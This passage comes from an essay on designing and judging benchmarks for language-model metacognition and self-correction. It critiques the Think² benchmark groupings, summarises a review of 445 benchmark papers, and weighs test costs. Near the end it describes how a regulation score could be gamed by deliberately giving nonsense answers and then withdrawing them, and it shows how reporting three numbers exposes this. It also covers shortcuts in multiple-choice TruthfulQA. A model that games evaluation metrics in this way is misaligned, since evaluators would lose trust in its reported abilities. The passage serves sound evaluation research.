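To test correction, the evaluator could write harder versions of the house problem, with awkward prices and several rounds of repairs, until the model solves about half. The new numbers would make memorised answers useless. The evaluator would then show the model its own solution in a new turn and ask whether to keep or replace it, without hinting whether the solution was right.

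Suppose the model always solves 60 of 200 problems, never solves another 60, and solves each of the remaining 80 half the time. It should get about 100 right on the first attempt. The table compares the results of an imagined review with the average results expected from the other policies.

| Policy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
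| Replace every answer with a new attempt | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Take the most common of three answers | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| Review and decide | 24 | 4 | 120 |

Replacing every answer with a second attempt has no overall effect because the first attempt is as likely to be correct as the second. Voting helps because correct answers agree, while wrong ones often differ. The voting figures assume that no two wrong answers match and that the first answer stands if all three differ. The review solves 10 more problems than voting, which is half of its apparent gain.

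The model might still be choosing which solutions to replace based on their length. An outside predictor that made the same choice from the wording of the problems would test this. Asking the model to identify the first faulty step before it revises a solution would help separate locating errors from repairing them.

### Judging the groups in Think²

Elenjical and colleagues sorted their six benchmarks into three groups: sequential planning, execution tracing with error diagnosis, and resistance to deception. The tasks do differ in these ways, but most of them need changes before they can test regulation.

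| Group | Benchmark | Main problem | Useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | GSM8K | Few errors by Qwen, and no score for the plan | Harder versions, with a choice to keep or revise |
| Planning | AIME | Almost no right answers from either model | A stronger model or a much higher token limit |
| Planning | MBPP | The prompt includes the tests that the code must pass | Hide some tests and let the model withdraw its code |
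| Tracing | CRUXEval-O | Tracks a program's state, not the model's thinking | Ask which predicted outputs are doubtful |
| Diagnosis | "CorrectBench" | No separate counts of repaired and spoiled answers | Include known numbers of right and wrong answers |
| Deception | TruthfulQA | Knowing the facts is enough, and the prompts warn of myths | A neutral prompt and credit for abstaining |

A problem can require a plan without testing whether the solver regulates its planning. A model might follow a familiar method for a GSM8K problem, or make a good plan for an AIME problem but run out of tokens. A test of planning as regulation would score the plan separately from the answer, or give the model one budget for many problems, as Fan and colleagues did.

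The tests in the MBPP prompts give the model expected outputs to check its program against, though they don't indicate that the program is wrong. MBPP therefore partly tests checking against an answer key. Its difficulty is suitable, however, since both models solved between about 65% and 85% of the problems.

The case for CRUXEval-O conflates monitoring a program with monitoring oneself. Elenjical and colleagues write that it tests monitoring because the model has to track variables as a program runs, but those variables belong to the object-level task. A model that correctly records that x is now 7 is monitoring the program. It would be monitoring itself if it judged that it had probably lost track of x.

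The error-diagnosis task labelled CorrectBench comes closest to meeting the six steps, because the model reviews an earlier answer without being told whether it was right. But unless we know how many earlier answers were right, we can't compare the scores with what a model would get by keeping every answer.

Their volunteer study gives some evidence that the Brown prompt does more than make the model readier to change its answers. With that prompt, the model tried to fix 13 of 24 errors, and 12 of those fixes improved the answer. With the other prompts, it tried to fix 20 of 43 errors, but only seven fixes improved the answer. The model attempted fixes at similar rates, so the difference is mostly in their quality. But the study tracked only responses that contained an error, so it didn't count how many correct answers the model spoiled by changing them.

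On TruthfulQA, a model can avoid repeating a myth by revising its initial answer, or it may have already learned that the myth is false and have nothing to correct. The system prompt also instructs the model to avoid misconceptions, and every prompt except the plain one repeats some version of this advice. The Brown prompt's benefit was small. Llama's scores correspond to 418 correct answers out of 817 with the Brown prompt and 405 with the plain prompt, and Qwen's correspond to 414 and 408.

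Multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA also allow shortcuts to the right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators acknowledged that showing all the options together allows such shortcuts, and offered a two-option replacement. *Judging by the Cover* found that six surface features, including word count and the number of negations, still help separate true answers from false ones in that version. The prompts printed by Elenjical and colleagues show no options, so these shortcuts matter here only if the team used a multiple-choice version for scoring.

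### Common failings in 445 benchmark papers

Many of these problems are common in benchmarks of all kinds. Bean and colleagues, in their November 2025 review of 445 papers from leading conferences, found a weakness in nearly every one. These figures are the most relevant to tests of metacognition:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition, among papers that give one | 47.8% |
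| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Score at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Require structured answers, such as JSON, at least partly | 21.1% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The lack of statistics is especially serious for regulation, because the scores often depend on few errors. The threefold gain that Elenjical and colleagues reported was based on 67 errors in total.

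Many benchmarks also reuse old questions, though the review gives inconsistent figures. Its results section reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks, but its recommendations say 38.2% reused benchmarks or human exams. The second figure should be larger because it covers a broader category.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: benchmark designers should define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, sample representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice on sampling applies to AIME, whose problems use convenient numbers because they are written for people without calculators. Success on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. A model that catches its own arithmetic errors on AIME might not catch them with larger numbers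 either.

To prepare for contamination, they suggest keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in training data and remove it. Error analysis means reading the failures to check whether they reflect the intended ability. For the birth-year test, the evaluator would read a sample of the answers that were marked wrong and that the model kept. If many gave the right year in an unexpected format, the problem would be the marking.

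They also apply the recommendations to GSM8K. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but ask for more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. They suggest rating how much reading and reasoning each problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues did with their demand rubrics. Interpreting GSM8K as a test of metacognition is a further stretch, because it could satisfy all eight recommendations as a mathematics test and still give the model no opportunity to act on uncertainty about its answers.

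### What a better test costs

The procedure needs many more model calls than an ordinary benchmark. Choosing 200 questions from 1,000 candidates, with five attempts at each, takes 5,000 answers before the test begins. The questions will also suit one model better than another. An evaluator who wants to rank several models can give each its own questions, which equalises accuracy but means the models take different tests. The evaluator can instead use a shared set with a wide range of difficulty, but many of its questions will be too easy or too hard to be useful for any given model.

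Restricting a model to "keep" or "withdraw" makes its decisions easy to score, but the model may misunderstand the options or have a habit of always answering. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can use the required format. In the birth-year test, the evaluator could add trivial sums and questions about invented scientists. A model that withdraws "2 + 2 = 4", or keeps a birth year for an invented scientist, may have a problem with the format or a fixed habit, so evaluators should interpret its other choices cautiously.

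With planted errors, an evaluator knows exactly where each fault is and can use questions that the model can answer. But Tsui found that models repaired the same planted error much less often in their own reply than in a user's message, so the result depends on where the evaluator puts the error. Natural errors are more realistic, but someone has to find the faulty step in each solution. The best compromise is probably to use both kinds and report their results separately.

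Developers can also game a regulation score. In the birth-year example, the model withdrew 56 wrong answers and 18 right ones. Suppose it instead gave a nonsense year whenever it was in doubt and then withdrew it. It would have 98 wrong answers, of which it withdrew 74 (76%), and 102 right ones, of which it withdrew none. The difference between the two withdrawal rates would rise from 55 to 76 percentage points, even though monitoring had not improved. The points score would still be 30, and initial accuracy would fall from 60% to 51%, so reporting all three numbers would let readers detect the gaming.

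Training on the test's subject is harder to detect. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracked accuracy mainly on questions similar to the training data, so a model could learn to judge its answers about scientists' birth years and remain overconfident about medicine. To detect this, the evaluator needs to hold back whole subjects from training, because a random sample of questions would cover the same subject the model trained on.
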